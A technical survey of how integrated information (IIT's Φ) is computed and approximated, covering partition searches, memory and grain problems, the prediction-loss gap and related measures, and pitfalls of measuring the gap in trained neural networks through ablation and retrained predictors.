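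Hidaka and Oizumi applied this algorithm to the mutual information between parts, a measure close to the one in IIT 1.0. In *Efficient Algorithms for Searching the Minimum Information Partition in Integrated Information Theory*, Kitazono, Kanai and Oizumi (2017) tested it on two measures that are not submodular, stochastic interaction and geometric integrated information. Stochastic interaction measures the extra uncertainty about the next state that comes from predicting each part only from its own past. Geometric integrated information measures only the influences between parts over time and excludes correlations between them at a single moment.

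Networks of 14 units are small enough to check all 8,191 two-part divisions. In simulations of such networks with linear dynamics and Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, Queyranne's algorithm found the minimum partition every time for stochastic interaction. For geometric integrated information, it succeeded in all the randomly wired networks and in 97% of networks made of two halves with no connections between them. When it failed, it always chose the second or third best partition, so the measured value changed little. But in those cases it isolated a single unit when the correct partition separated the halves, which could badly mislead someone who wants to know where a system divides and not just how much it loses.

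From their fitted curves, Kitazono and colleagues estimate that stochastic interaction for 100 units takes 197 seconds with Queyranne's algorithm and 1.16 × 10²⁵ seconds, or more than 10¹⁷ years, with an exhaustive search. Geometric integrated information takes longer with Queyranne's algorithm, an estimated two days and a little more for 100 units, because each evaluation involves its own optimisation.

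Nobody can check the true minimum at such sizes, so they compared Queyranne's algorithm with a Monte Carlo search, which moves at random among partitions but favours those with low loss. It runs several searches in parallel, some of which accept high-loss partitions more often, and swaps their positions so that none stays stuck at a poor partition. In networks of 50 units, the two methods always agreed on the partition for stochastic interaction. They also agreed on all 15 one-minute stretches of a recording from 64 pairs of electrodes on a monkey's brain. For the recording, Queyranne's algorithm needed 87,423 evaluations and the Monte Carlo search needed about 608,000 on average. The Monte Carlo search had typically reached its final answer after about 16,000, but a user could not have known that. Agreement between two such different methods is good evidence that both found the minimum,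 though it isn't proof.

Toker and Sommer instead used what Kitazono and colleagues describe as a graph-based approach. They treated correlations between units as the links of a graph, used spectral clustering to propose a few partitions, and calculated geometric integrated information only for those. In its simplest form, spectral clustering uses the Fiedler vector, which gives each unit a number calculated from the graph's links, and separates the units with positive numbers from those with negative numbers, so it doesn't have to search through partitions. However, it chooses partitions based on correlation, and the partition with the weakest correlations between its parts may not be the one with the least integrated information.

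None of these methods carries over directly to φ_s. Kitazono and colleagues point out that normalisation can destroy submodularity even for mutual information, and IIT 4.0 normalises every loss. Queyranne's algorithm also needs the two parts to be interchangeable, which they are not under one-way cuts, because cutting A's influence on B differs from cutting B's influence on A. Allowing three parts would raise the number of evaluations from the cube of the system's size to its sixth power. After finding the minimum partition of one set, we would still have to search all the other candidate sets.

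Other proposals change the quantity being computed. *Estimations of Integrated Information Based on Algorithmic Complexity and Dynamic Querying* (2019) replaces the exhaustive comparison of probability distributions with a search guided by algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that reproduces a pattern. Griffith proposes measures based on synergy, the information that several parts carry jointly but none carries alone, and suggests that these might make one-way cuts unnecessary. But two units that copy each other perfectly have 2 ibits of integrated information on the cause side under the 2023 formulas and none under Griffith's first measure. Griffith considers zero the better answer because the information never comes together in any one place, so he is arguing for a different idea of integration more than for a measure that is easier to compute.

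### Systems with memory

IIT's formulas require the probability of the next state to depend only on the present state. In many systems, it also depends on earlier states. Suppose a clock moves from A to B to C and back to A, so that its present position determines its next one. Someone who records only whether the clock is at A will write "A, not A, not A, A" and so on. After "not A", the next entry could be "A" or "not A", and you have to look at the entry before it to know which.

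If an experimenter sets the clock to "not A", the probability that A comes next depends on how she chooses between B and C. It is 0 if she always chooses B, 1 if she always chooses C, and one half if she chooses each equally often. Equal weights seem the natural choice, since IIT gives all starting states equal weight, but we can apply them here only because the clock's hidden positions are known and few.

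Barrett and colleagues argue that memory leaves IIT's quantities undefined for real physical systems. The theory requires comparing φ_s across every grain, meaning every way of dividing matter into units, time into steps and each unit's behaviour into states. If a single grain has memory, its φ_s has no definite value, and neither does the maximum over all grains. Brain dynamics have memory at the grains modellers typically use.

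In 2019, Barrett and Mediano considered repairing this by giving equal weight to every possible past history, but for some systems the result never converges as more of the past is included. One example is a random walk, in which each step starts from where the last one ended. Kleiner and Tull suggested another repair in 2021, using whole future trajectories along with the next state in the calculation. Barrett and colleagues answer that IIT still requires working out how one part of a system evolves when the state of another part is unknown. Assigning probabilities to the other part's present state does not settle that if its past matters too.

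*PyPhi* treats the absence of memory as a condition for using the method. It describes this as a reasonable assumption for a transition table that comes from perturbing the units, but warns that tables estimated from recordings such as EEG may not satisfy it. A defender of IIT could add that the clock itself has no memory, so the problem is in the coarse record. But the theory is supposed to find the right grain by calculation, so it needs either a value for the coarse grains or a reason derived from its axioms to leave them out.

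Barrett and colleagues suspect that the only solution may be to rewrite the theory in terms of the geometry of a system's present configuration, without reference to past or future states. They acknowledge that this would considerably change the theory's foundations by making causal mechanisms less central.

### Continuous quantities and the choice of grain

The voltage across a neuron's membrane varies continuously, and no uniform distribution exists over a continuous quantity without fixed limits, so IIT cannot give all voltages equal weight. Barrett and colleagues note that hard limits would solve this problem, but membrane voltages don't have any. Even with limits, the result would depend on the scale of measurement, because giving equal weight to every value of a quantity does not give equal weight to every value of its logarithm. One can sort the voltages into a finite number of bins,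 but it is uncertain whether IIT's quantities would stay finite as the bins became narrower.

Barrett and colleagues also see a conflict with physics, because IIT describes discrete units that change in discrete steps, whereas the most successful fundamental theories describe continuous fields in continuous time. They suggest reformulating IIT in terms of fields, which might also produce better measures for brain recordings. This objection matters most if IIT is meant as a universal law, as Tononi and his colleagues intend, and less if it is meant only as a useful description of neurons.

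Under IIT's exclusion postulate, the right bins, units and time steps are the ones that give the highest φ_s. The grain is therefore calculated, not set by convention, and the calculation is feasible in toy systems. Mayner and colleagues, for example, compared two noisy AND gates with one larger unit. The 2017 version of PyPhi relied on users to describe the system at the right grain, though it included a preliminary module for comparing several grains.

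Searching through every grain, meaning every choice of units, states and time step, also multiplies the computation. Ten two-state units can be grouped in 115,975 ways, including the one that leaves every unit separate. A group of three has eight joint states, which can be sorted into "on" and "off" in 254 ways, and the length of the time step must also be chosen. Real neurons are harder still because they contain smaller parts, down to individual particles, while the toy models treat their units as indivisible. According to Barrett and colleagues, nobody has investigated how to search through all the grains of a realistic system, and nobody has run the full calculation on a realistic model of any physical system.

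### Ties

Even a small system of two-state units without memory can have more than one value of Φ. A group of units may have two equally irreducible causes or effects, and the theory needs one cause and one effect. Suppose that one distinction could have either "B on" or "C on" as its effect, and that a second distinction concerns only B. The two distinctions overlap only if "B on" is chosen, and this overlap creates a relation that adds to Φ. Hanson and Walker have argued that ties prevent IIT 3.0 from assigning a system a unique Φ.

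IIT's rule for breaking ties between cuts gives φ_s a single value even when the minimum partition is not unique. For tied causes and effects, Mayeux defines a maximum Φ over all permitted choices. His lower bound for the ring holds for every such choice.

Exact ties are unlikely in a network whose connection strengths come from training or biology, but a near-tie can be almost as troublesome because of the jumps in φ_s that He and colleagues found. They fitted models to data from small networks and predicted 262,144 transitions almost perfectly, with an average error below 0.00004 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Despite this accuracy, φ_s was wrong by more than 20% in 1% of the fits.

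He and colleagues therefore recommend testing whether φ_s exceeds a threshold instead of estimating its exact value. At one tie, where φ_s jumps and ordinary estimates were off by 0.80 bits, 65,536 observed transitions were enough to establish that φ_s was above 0.31 bits on either side of the jump. For one family of four-unit networks, they proved that only six of the 150 cuts matter. A test based on that proof needed a median of about 39,000 transitions to show that φ_s was above 1.004 bits.

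## How can a loss of predictive accuracy stand in for Φ?

Calculating Φ for a brain would require putting it into each of its possible states, which nobody can do, but anyone with a recording of its activity can try to forecast it. If the parts of a system depend on one another, forecasts should get worse when each part is forecast from its own state alone. The prediction-loss gap measures how much worse they get. Like Φ, it is based on the division that does the least damage, but it measures that damage as lost predictive accuracy instead of lost causal power.

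### Deriving the gap

Let X be the present state of a system and X′ its next state, and let a partition divide the system into parts A and B. One forecaster sees all of X and gives probabilities for X′. A second sees only A and forecasts A′, and a third sees only B and forecasts B′. Then

gap = (log loss for A′ from A) + (log loss for B′ from B) − (log loss for X′ from X)

The losses for the two parts can be added because multiplying the probabilities for A′ and B′ gives a forecast for the whole system, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The gap is therefore the extra loss from forecasting the parts as if they were unconnected.

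An ideal forecaster's log loss equals the conditional entropy, written H, so with ideal forecasters

gap = H(A′ | A) + H(B′ | B) − H(X′ | X)

With ideal forecasters, this gap is never negative, because a forecaster who sees the whole system could always multiply the other two forecasts and do no worse than they do. The gap is then the stochastic interaction that Kitazono and colleagues used in their partition searches. The mathematician Nihat Ay had introduced this measure in a context that *Improved Measures of Integrated Information* describes as unrelated to IIT. With imperfect forecasters, the gap can be negative, because each forecaster's errors affect it.

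In the example of the two units that copy each other's last state with reliability 0.9, someone who sees both units still has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about each one's next state, or 0.94 bits in total. Someone who sees only A learns nothing about A's next state, which copies B, and so has a full bit of uncertainty about it. The same is true of B, so the separate uncertainties total 2 bits, and the gap is 2 − 0.94 = 1.06 bits.

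The 2008 measure gave the same figure for this pair. Mediano and colleagues show that averaging the 2008 loss over all present states gives the formula above, applied from the present to the past, with every past state equally likely. The gap instead weights states by how often the system visits them. In a stationary system, one whose statistics do not change over time, predicting the past from the present gives the same gap as predicting the future. The gap is therefore close to a version of the 2008 measure based on observation instead of intervention.

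The proxy for Φ is the gap at the minimum partition, found by computing the gap for every partition, or for as many as a search can cover.

### Whole-minus-sum information

Integrated information is often described as the information in a whole beyond the sum of its parts. Taken literally, this gives a second formula:

whole-minus-sum = I(X; X′) − I(A; A′) − I(B; B′)

Here I is mutual information, so each term measures how much a present state reveals about a next state. Because conditional entropy is entropy minus mutual information, H(A′ | A) can be written as H(A′) − I(A; A′), and the other two terms of the gap can be rewritten in the same way. Substituting them gives

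gap = whole-minus-sum + [H(A′) + H(B′) − H(X′)]

The bracket is the mutual information between A′ and B′, which measures how strongly the parts' next states are correlated. It is zero for the copying pair, so whole-minus-sum information is also 1.06 bits. The corresponding term was always zero in the 2008 measure because that measure makes all past states equally likely, which leaves the parts' past states uncorrelated. Both formulas describe that measure, but they give different results for systems that are only observed.

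Suppose a fresh coin toss sets both units to the same value at every step. Neither unit influences the other, and the present state carries no information about the next one. Forecasting the units separately gives a loss of 1 bit per unit, or 2 bits in total, while forecasting them together gives a loss of only 1 bit. The gap is therefore 1 bit, even though whole-minus-sum information is 0. The gap arises entirely because the joint forecast can specify that the units will match, not because it uses the whole present state.

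Now suppose that a single toss at the start sets both units permanently. Each unit predicts its own next state perfectly, so the gap is 0. But the whole carries 1 bit about its next state and so does each part, which makes whole-minus-sum information 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 bit. (The probabilities here cover many repetitions of the first toss, since within any one run nothing changes.)

Both problems appear at once if the two units display the same sticky coin, which turns over with probability 0.1 at each step.

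| System | Gap (bits) | Whole-minus-sum (bits) | Correlation between next states (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying pair, reliability 0.9 | 1.06 | 1.06 | 0 |
| Fresh shared toss at each step | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| One permanent shared toss | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Shared sticky coin | 0.47 | −0.53 | 1 |

The gap can be split up in another way, which shows when it gives a false alarm:

gap = T(B→A) + T(A→B) + I(A′; B′ | X)

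T(B→A) is the transfer entropy from B to A, which measures how much knowing B improves a forecast of A′ that already uses A. The last term is the correlation that remains between the next states once the whole present state is known. The copying pair has a transfer entropy of 0.53 bits in each direction and no remaining correlation. For the fresh shared toss, both transfer entropies are zero and the remaining correlation is 1 bit.

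IIT's own models assume there is no such remaining correlation. In a recording, it can arise if an unrecorded source drives both parts, or if the readings are so far apart in time that A can affect B between one reading and the next. Only the second case involves real influence between the parts, and we cannot distinguish the two cases from the gap in predictive accuracy alone.

### Measures built from regression errors

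In *Practical Measures of Integrated Information for Time-Series Data* (2011), Barrett and Seth used the whole-minus-sum formula. They called the result Φ_E, with E for "empirical", because it uses the distribution of states that actually occurred. Estimating entropies from a recording usually takes a lot of data, but if the variables are Gaussian, the entropies can be calculated from their covariances, which are easy to estimate.

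For other variables, Barrett and Seth proposed an autoregressive measure, Φ_AR, based on the errors of linear regression. One regresses the next state of the whole system on its present state, does the same for each part alone, and records the errors. The loss at a partition is then

½ log( |Σ(X)| / |Σ(E_X)| ) − ½ log( |Σ(A)| / |Σ(E_A)| ) − ½ log( |Σ(B)| / |Σ(E_B)| )

Σ(X) is the covariance matrix of the whole system's state, and Σ(E_X) is that of its regression errors. The bars denote the determinant, a single number for the overall spread, which for one variable is the variance. Each term measures how much regression reduces the spread. Φ_AR is the loss at the minimum partition. Barrett and Seth used regressions that predict the past from the present, but the result is the same in either direction.

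For Gaussian variables each term equals the corresponding mutual information, so Φ_AR equals Φ_E. The same regressions also give the prediction-loss gap, which for Gaussian variables is

gap = ½ log( |Σ(E_A)| × |Σ(E_B)| / |Σ(E_X)| )

For other variables, linear regression can miss dependence altogether. If a unit's next value is the product of two other units' values, and those values are independent and each have a mean of zero, the regression finds no connection.

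Barrett and Seth tested Φ_AR on nine networks of eight units, replacing the Gaussian noise with exponentially distributed noise. In ten trials of 3,000 time points each, the values were about the same as with Gaussian noise. That is encouraging, but every unit still responded linearly to its inputs, so the test did not cover the nonlinear dependence that linear regression misses.

They also calculated the gap-based version of the measure and found that it behaved much like Φ_E. For a ring with connections in both directions, for example, Φ_E was 0.128 nats and the gap was 0.139. For an open chain, both were 0.032. But in all these networks each unit received independent noise, the condition under which the two measures are least likely to diverge.

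Estimates were unstable for one of the networks, a two-way ring with added shortcuts. Two of its partitions had nearly the same normalised loss, 0.0213 and 0.0218, but their raw losses were 0.127 and 0.097. Estimates from simulated recordings clustered around one raw loss or the other, depending on which partition had the lower estimated normalised loss. Six of ten trials came close to the true value with 3,000 time points, but only four of ten did with 10,000. The instability comes from choosing a partition by its normalised loss and then reporting its raw loss. The same kind of two-stage rule makes φ_s jump, so replacing causal power with prediction does not remove that problem.

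### Repairing the two defects

Oizumi, Amari and colleagues (2015) argued in *Measuring integrated information from the decoding perspective* that a measure of integrated information must never be negative and must never exceed the information that the whole system carries about its own past. Whole-minus-sum information can be negative, and the gap can exceed that upper limit.

They illustrated this with two units whose next values are each 0.4 times the sum of both present values, plus Gaussian noise. The connections stay the same, and only the correlation c between the units' noise changes. The regression formulas give these values in bits.

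| Noise correlation c | Information in the whole | Whole-minus-sum | Gap | Average transfer entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.74 | −0.29 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.74 | −0.65 | 1.24 | 0.02 |

As the noise becomes more correlated, the two units become more alike, so seeing the second adds less to what the first already shows. When the noise is uncorrelated, seeing the second unit as well as the first reduces the error variance of a forecast for the first from 1.24 to 1. At a correlation of 0.9, it reduces the variance only from 1.03 to 1. Yet the gap quadruples over this range and ends well above the 0.74 bits that the whole system carries.

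The decoding measure of Oizumi and colleagues, Φ* (phi star), stays within both limits. It measures how much information about the past someone can recover from the present while wrongly assuming the parts are independent. With the shared sticky coin, if one unit shows heads, the odds are 9 to 1 that the coin showed heads a step ago. Someone who assumes the two units are independent multiplies the odds and gets 81 to 1, counting the same evidence twice.

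Overconfidence of this kind does not destroy information, because a uniform correction can undo it. Φ* therefore allows one correction, which raises all the mistaken probabilities to a power β:

Φ* = I(X; X′) − I*(X; X′)

where I* is the information recovered with the best choice of β. For the sticky coin the best β is ½, which brings 81 to 1 back to 9 to 1. Nothing is lost, so Φ* is zero, as it should be for two copies of one coin. It is also zero for the fresh shared toss, where there is no information to lose. For the copying pair it is 1.06 bits, because each unit's own state says nothing about its past. More generally, Oizumi and colleagues proved that Φ* equals the average 2008 measure whenever all past states are equally likely.

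Φ* is limited in practice because it has a usable formula only for discrete and Gaussian variables, not for continuous variables in general. Mediano and colleagues had to correct the published Gaussian formula. Φ* also uses a single β for the whole system, and it cannot be written as a simple combination of entropies, which makes it harder to interpret than the gap.

The geometric measure, Φ_G, repairs the same two defects by comparing the system with its nearest disconnected model:

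Φ_G = minimum of D(p ‖ q), where q(A′ | X) = q(A′ | A) and q(B′ | X) = q(B′ | B)

Here p is the system's actual distribution over present and next states, and q ranges over all models in which each part's next state depends only on that part's present state. The parts in such a model may still be correlated at any given moment. All three shared-coin systems satisfy this condition, so their Φ_G is zero. No direct formula for the best q is known, so Φ_G takes much longer to compute than the gap.

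Two other measures deal with information that more than one part holds. Whole-minus-sum information goes negative because it subtracts this information once for each part that holds it, although the whole contains it only once. Integrated synergy, ψ, subtracts it only once. It takes the information that the whole carries about its next state and subtracts everything the parts can provide separately, leaving only what they provide jointly.

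Calculating this requires a measure of how much of the parts' information is duplicated, and ordinary information theory does not provide one. Two parts have four kinds of information about a target: what only the first supplies, what only the second supplies, what both supply, and what they supply only jointly. But ordinary information theory gives only three mutual informations, one for each part and one for the pair. Working out all four kinds therefore requires an added definition of duplicated information, and researchers have not agreed on one.

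Φ_R is the whole-minus-sum information with the duplicated information added back once. A simple definition of the duplicated information is the smallest of the four mutual informations between either part's present state and either part's next state. For the single permanent toss, all four are 1 bit, so Φ_R is −1 + 1 = 0. For the copying pair, A's present state carries no information about A′, so the smallest is zero and Φ_R remains 1.06 bits. In the Gaussian example, Φ_R falls from 0.43 to 0.22 to 0.05 bits as the noise correlation rises from 0 to 0.5 to 0.9. These values depend on the definition of duplicated information, as do those of ψ.

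Mayama, Akita and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging integrated information theory and the free-energy principle in living neuronal networks*, applied Φ_R to neurons grown on arrays of electrodes. They calculated Φ_R for pairs of electrodes that responded selectively to the stimuli, treated each value as the strength of a link, and looked for the cut through the weakest links. Using pairs makes large recordings manageable, but it leaves out any information that only three or more electrodes carry jointly.

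The cultures received patterns of electrical pulses produced by two hidden sources. Over 100 sessions, the cultures' variational free energy fell, meaning that a model fitted to their activity explained the pulses better. The Φ_R score rose early and then declined or levelled off. Its strongest correlation, 0.89, was with how much each stimulus changed the model's estimates of the sources. A system can therefore get better at prediction while its measured integration falls.

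### How the measures behave in simulation

Mediano and colleagues compared whole-minus-sum information, the gap, Φ*, Φ_G, ψ and causal density on the same simulated linear networks with Gaussian noise. Causal density is the average transfer entropy between pairs of units or parts, and needs no minimum partition. To keep differences in partition rules from affecting the results, the researchers considered only splits into equal halves and used the one with the smallest raw loss, without normalising.

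They began with the two-unit network of Oizumi and colleagues, then turned to an eight-unit network that Barrett and Seth had optimised for high Φ_E. Finally, they generated random networks and averaged the results across 50 networks for each setting. In each case they increased the correlation between the units' noise.

| Measure | Two units | Optimised eight-unit network | Random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
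| Gap | Rises without limit | Rises without limit | Rises |
| Whole-minus-sum | Falls below zero | Stays positive | Falls |
| Φ* | Falls to zero | Falls slightly | Rises |
| ψ | Falls to zero | Rises slightly | Falls |
| Causal density | Falls to zero | Falls slightly | Falls |
| Φ_G | Does not change | Rises slightly | Rises moderately |

Whether Φ* and ψ rise or fall depends on the kind of network. Two researchers who applied different measures to the same recording could reach opposite conclusions about whether integration had increased.

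Mediano and colleagues argue that a good measure should approach zero in the two-unit network as the noise becomes perfectly correlated, because the whole is then just two copies of one part. Only three of the six measures, Φ*, ψ and causal density, meet this standard. The standard is open to dispute for Φ_G, because the connections between the units are equally strong at every level of noise correlation. Someone who thinks of integration as wiring would therefore expect no change, and IIT's idea of causal power is closer to that view. The gap fails on either view, since it rises while the wiring stays the same and the units become copies of each other.

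They also compared six eight-unit networks with different wiring, all scaled to the same overall coupling strength and given uncorrelated noise. The measures agreed better on these networks. Most ranked a simple one-way ring highest, and all ranked the fully connected network lowest because its units are so strongly correlated. But the rankings depend a good deal on the scaling. The coupling strength was 0.9, and activity would grow without limit at 1. At 0.5, the networks that Barrett and Seth had optimised scored higher than the ring.

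The rankings also don't match small-world structure, a common idea of structural complexity. A small-world network combines tight local clusters with a few long-range shortcuts, as brains do. For Φ*, Φ_G and ψ, the correlation between a network's rank and its small-world index was about −0.4. With only six networks, this is weak evidence of a negative relationship, but it doesn't support the assumption that more intricate wiring means a higher score.

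Mediano and colleagues also used the random networks to test the common expectation that integrated information should be greatest when the units are neither independent nor perfectly correlated. Φ*, ψ, Φ_G and causal density all peaked at intermediate levels of correlation. As correlation increased, the gap mostly rose and whole-minus-sum information mostly fell. They concluded that the gap largely reflects correlated noise and is not very sensitive to coupling, and that whole-minus-sum information is erratic. They judged ψ, Φ* and causal density the most promising of the six measures.

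This is a serious weakness of the gap, but it applies mainly where the noise is correlated. If the parts share no unrecorded source and the readings are frequent enough, the gap reduces to the sum of the two transfer entropies, which is twice the causal density of a two-part system. Having the forecaster that sees the whole system predict each part separately removes any remaining correlation and gives the same sum. The gap is still attractive for learned models because it is simple to obtain. These models already forecast their next input or state, and their log loss is easy to measure.

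Seth, a co-author of both the 2011 measures and the comparison, accepts that all of them depart from IIT's definition. In neurobanter's *Be careful what you measure*, he describes this as an advantage, because the recent versions of IIT are extremely hard to test and these measures are meant to be used on data. The drawback, Mediano and colleagues explain, is that a measure based on observed frequencies describes a system's dynamics (what it tends to do), whereas IIT's measures describe its mechanism, including how it would respond in states it never enters.

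### From IIT's definitions to prediction error

The gap can be traced to the 2008 measure, but later versions of IIT define information differently. Kearney (2026), in *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation*, tries to connect IIT 3.0 to prediction error using maximum caliber, a method from statistical physics. Maximum caliber selects the probability distribution over a system's possible histories that has the highest entropy among those that fit some known constraints, and so assumes the least beyond them.

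Kearney defines information as how far the system's actual dynamics deviate from that baseline over a fixed period. IIT 3.0's distributions over causes and effects then follow from the same principle. For two kinds of system, Kearney shows that this deviation is equivalent to the prediction error of a matching predictive coding model, in which layers exchange predictions and prediction errors. The first is Markov chains observed for long enough that their averages follow a bell curve, and the second is Ising models, which are networks of two-state units that push one another towards the same or opposite states.

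On this account, integration is the difference between the prediction errors of the partitioned system and the intact system. The prediction-loss gap has the same form, so the account gives a reason to use the gap that does not depend on the 2008 version of the theory.

The derivation doesn't show that the two quantities are equal, however. Kearney's baseline starts by giving every possible history the same weight, much as IIT gives equal weight to every starting state, whereas the gap uses the histories that actually occurred. The equivalence with prediction error holds for particular predictive coding models built to match the system, and a network trained on ordinary data may not be one of them. The derivation also concerns IIT 3.0, so it doesn't show how the gap relates to φ_s, which no longer compares whole distributions.

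## How is the proxy applied to a trained network, and what can distort it?

Measuring the prediction-loss gap in a trained network requires a series of choices, most of which can change the result. Pigozzi and Levin (2026) faced most of these choices in *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis* when they measured Φ_R in agents that learn by reinforcement (trial and error guided by rewards), so their settings serve as examples here.

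1. Choose the units. These can be single activations, larger components or directions in the space of activations. Pigozzi and Levin used the 64 activations from which an agent selects its action. Units that never change have to go first, because isolating one of them loses nothing and would give the whole network a score of zero.
2. Choose the time step. In a recurrent network this is one update. In a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, it can run from one layer to the next or from one token (a word or piece of a word) to the next. Between layers, influence runs only forward and the weights differ each time, so there is no single repeated transition to measure. Between tokens, the next state depends on stored activations from all earlier tokens, so every forecaster needs the same stretch of the past.
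3. Choose the family of partitions, such as all two-part divisions or only equal halves. Mayama and colleagues, in a mathematical model of their neuron cultures, separated every unit from every other. That avoids a search, but it doesn't give the loss at the minimum partition.
4. Choose how to cut. One can freeze the network and overwrite the signals between its parts, or train a new predictor for each part.
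5. Choose the loss. Log loss on the next latent state gives the gap as defined. The rise in the network's loss on its own task, such as predicting the next token, instead measures how much that task depends on exchange between the parts. Pigozzi and Levin used Gaussian formulas after reshaping each unit's values towards a bell curve, but 28.53% of the units still failed a test for that shape.
6. Choose the normalisation, which determines how partitions of different sizes compete.
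7. Search for the minimum partition. Pigozzi and Levin used the Fiedler vector, then averaged the activations within each half. Their score therefore misses anything that a half encodes in a pattern without changing its average.
8. Run controls: an untrained network with the same architecture, shuffled data, and several networks trained from different random starting points, or seeds.

There are two ways to shuffle the data. The first scrambles the order of the time steps, which makes the present state useless for predicting the next one, so the gap measures only the correlation between the parts' next states. Subtracting this control from the real gap gives whole-minus-sum information. The second pairs part A from one run with part B from an unrelated run, which removes all dependence between the parts. The true gap is then zero, so any score is estimation error.

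Several seeds are necessary because equally accurate networks can work differently inside. When He and colleagues trained 30 recurrent networks to track whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones, all 30 reached 100% accuracy, but the smallest set of hidden units that carried the answer had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Pigozzi and Levin trained ten networks for each combination of task, architecture and learning method, and *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) used 30 per condition.

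### Lost information and model error

Overwriting a signal inside a frozen network is what interpretability researchers call ablation. The network then receives combinations of signals that it never met in training, and it may use the information it still has badly. The rise in log loss therefore has several components:

measured rise = gap + error of the cut network − error of the intact network

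Here "error" means the log loss beyond that of an ideal forecaster with the same information.

Suppose a network has learned the copying pair perfectly, so it gives a probability of 0.9 that A's next face will match B's present one, and the same probability that B's next face will match A's present one. It calculates these probabilities with a logistic function, a smooth S-shaped curve. The gap is 1.06 bits, but the measured rise in prediction loss depends on what replaces the missing face.

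| Replacement for the other unit's face | Resulting forecast | Measured rise (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero, with tails coded as 0 and heads as 1 | 0.9 for tails | 2.54 |
| Zero, with tails coded as −1 and heads as 1 | 0.5 | 1.06 |
| The average face | 0.5 | 1.06 |
| A random face, scoring each forecast separately | 0.9 for the random face | 2.54 |
| A random face, averaging the forecasts before scoring | 0.5 | 1.06 |

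In the two rows with 2.54 bits, the network remains 90% confident about a face it has no information about, and this overconfidence accounts for 1.47 of those bits. The first two rows differ only in how the programmer coded heads and tails. IIT's own cut works like the last row, because it averages over the noise before taking a logarithm.

The same problem is large in real networks. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish deletion, in which the network loses information, from spoofing, in which the replacement misleads the rest of the network. They replaced each component's output with the constant that gave the lowest loss, and proved that no other input-independent replacement can do better. They tested this on GPT-2 small, an early language model, using sentences where it must identify which of two people received something. For the median component,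 the best constant raised the loss only 11.1% as much as zeros did, 17.7% as much as values from random inputs, and 33.0% as much as averages. Most of the damage from the usual methods was therefore due to spoofing. However, they cut single components, so the proportions could differ for a cut through a whole network.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also describes zero as an arbitrary value and repeats its main experiments with averages. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) favors averages or values from other inputs because they keep activations closer to their usual range. But Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) proved in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that mixing coordinates from different natural states eventually produces unnatural ones, unless the natural states fill a box aligned with the axes. For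 example, if they fill a disc of radius 1, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc.

Checking that the altered activations look normal is also not enough. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to about 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on all the ordinary test prompts, but some interventions switched them on. Liu and Chen tested whether distance from natural activations could identify the interventions that got the expected answer through a planted pathway. Two common distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on a pronoun task and at most 0.62 on any task, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. A check on activity further along in the network scored at least 0.82 when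 the pathway pushed single units outside their normal range, but it was unreliable when every unit stayed within range. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on out-of-range units, so the problem may be rare in practice. However, these experiments concern changed answers, and the effect on a prediction-loss gap could differ.

Training a new predictor for each part avoids spoofing, because each predictor learns to use only what it receives. But even an efficient partition search can need tens of thousands of evaluations, and training a pair of networks for each one is impractical. A reasonable compromise is to search with linear regressions and train full predictors only for the few best partitions, though this could miss a good partition that scores poorly with linear regression.

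One can also keep the network frozen, fill in the missing part with values that occur alongside the remaining part, and average the forecasts before scoring them. If the intact network is an ideal forecaster, this average equals the ideal forecast from the remaining part alone. The difficulty is that this requires a model of one part given the other, a problem that *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) also describes in measuring how much a model relies on each input. In that setting, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues found in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) that conditional methods reduce or eliminate the reliance on unfamiliar inputs. Nobody seems to have tested these methods on the prediction-loss gap.

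The closest thing to a retrained cut in a large network comes from work on making language models faster. Engineers split each layer across several chips, which normally have to exchange activations, and then reduce that exchange. *Affinity-Aware Sharding for Delayed Tensor Parallelism* (2026) starts from a trained model, changes which units share a chip, and then trains the altered model to imitate the original. A better grouping of the same weights roughly halved the number of training steps needed to reach a target. The damage from a split therefore depends partly on how long the network has trained since the split, so a report of the gap should include the amount of retraining.

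### Dependence on the predictor

Retraining replaces the errors of a frozen network with the limits of whatever predictor takes its place. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supply the mathematics for this. They specify a family V of permitted predictors and define

H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average log loss that any predictor in V can reach for Y, given X

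If V contains every possible predictor, this is the ordinary conditional entropy. If it contains only linear predictors or networks of a certain size, the reduction in loss from seeing X is the information that such a predictor can use, called predictive V-information. The gap one measures is then

gap_V = H_V(A′ | A) + H_V(B′ | B) − H_V(X′ | X)

Xu and colleagues proved that enlarging the family never raises any of these entropies. Since two are added and one is subtracted, the gap can still rise or fall.

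A weak predictor can miss integration. Suppose A and B behave like fair coins, and A's next face is heads exactly when their present faces differ. A predictor that adds up separate contributions from A and B does no better than guessing, so it detects no connection. A predictor that can combine the two forecasts A perfectly, which adds 1 bit to the gap. A weak predictor can also indicate integration where a better one indicates none. Suppose part A contains two units whose difference determines its next state, and a unit in B happens to display that difference. The weak predictor then does better with access to B, even though A already contains the same information. Xu and colleagues similarly point out that decrypting a message adds no information in the usual sense but makes the information usable.

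*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional version, which measures what one variable adds to a prediction beyond what another already provides. This version suits the gap, which is meant to measure how much B helps to predict A′ once A is known. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), the boundary between structure and randomness depends on how much computing the observer can do.

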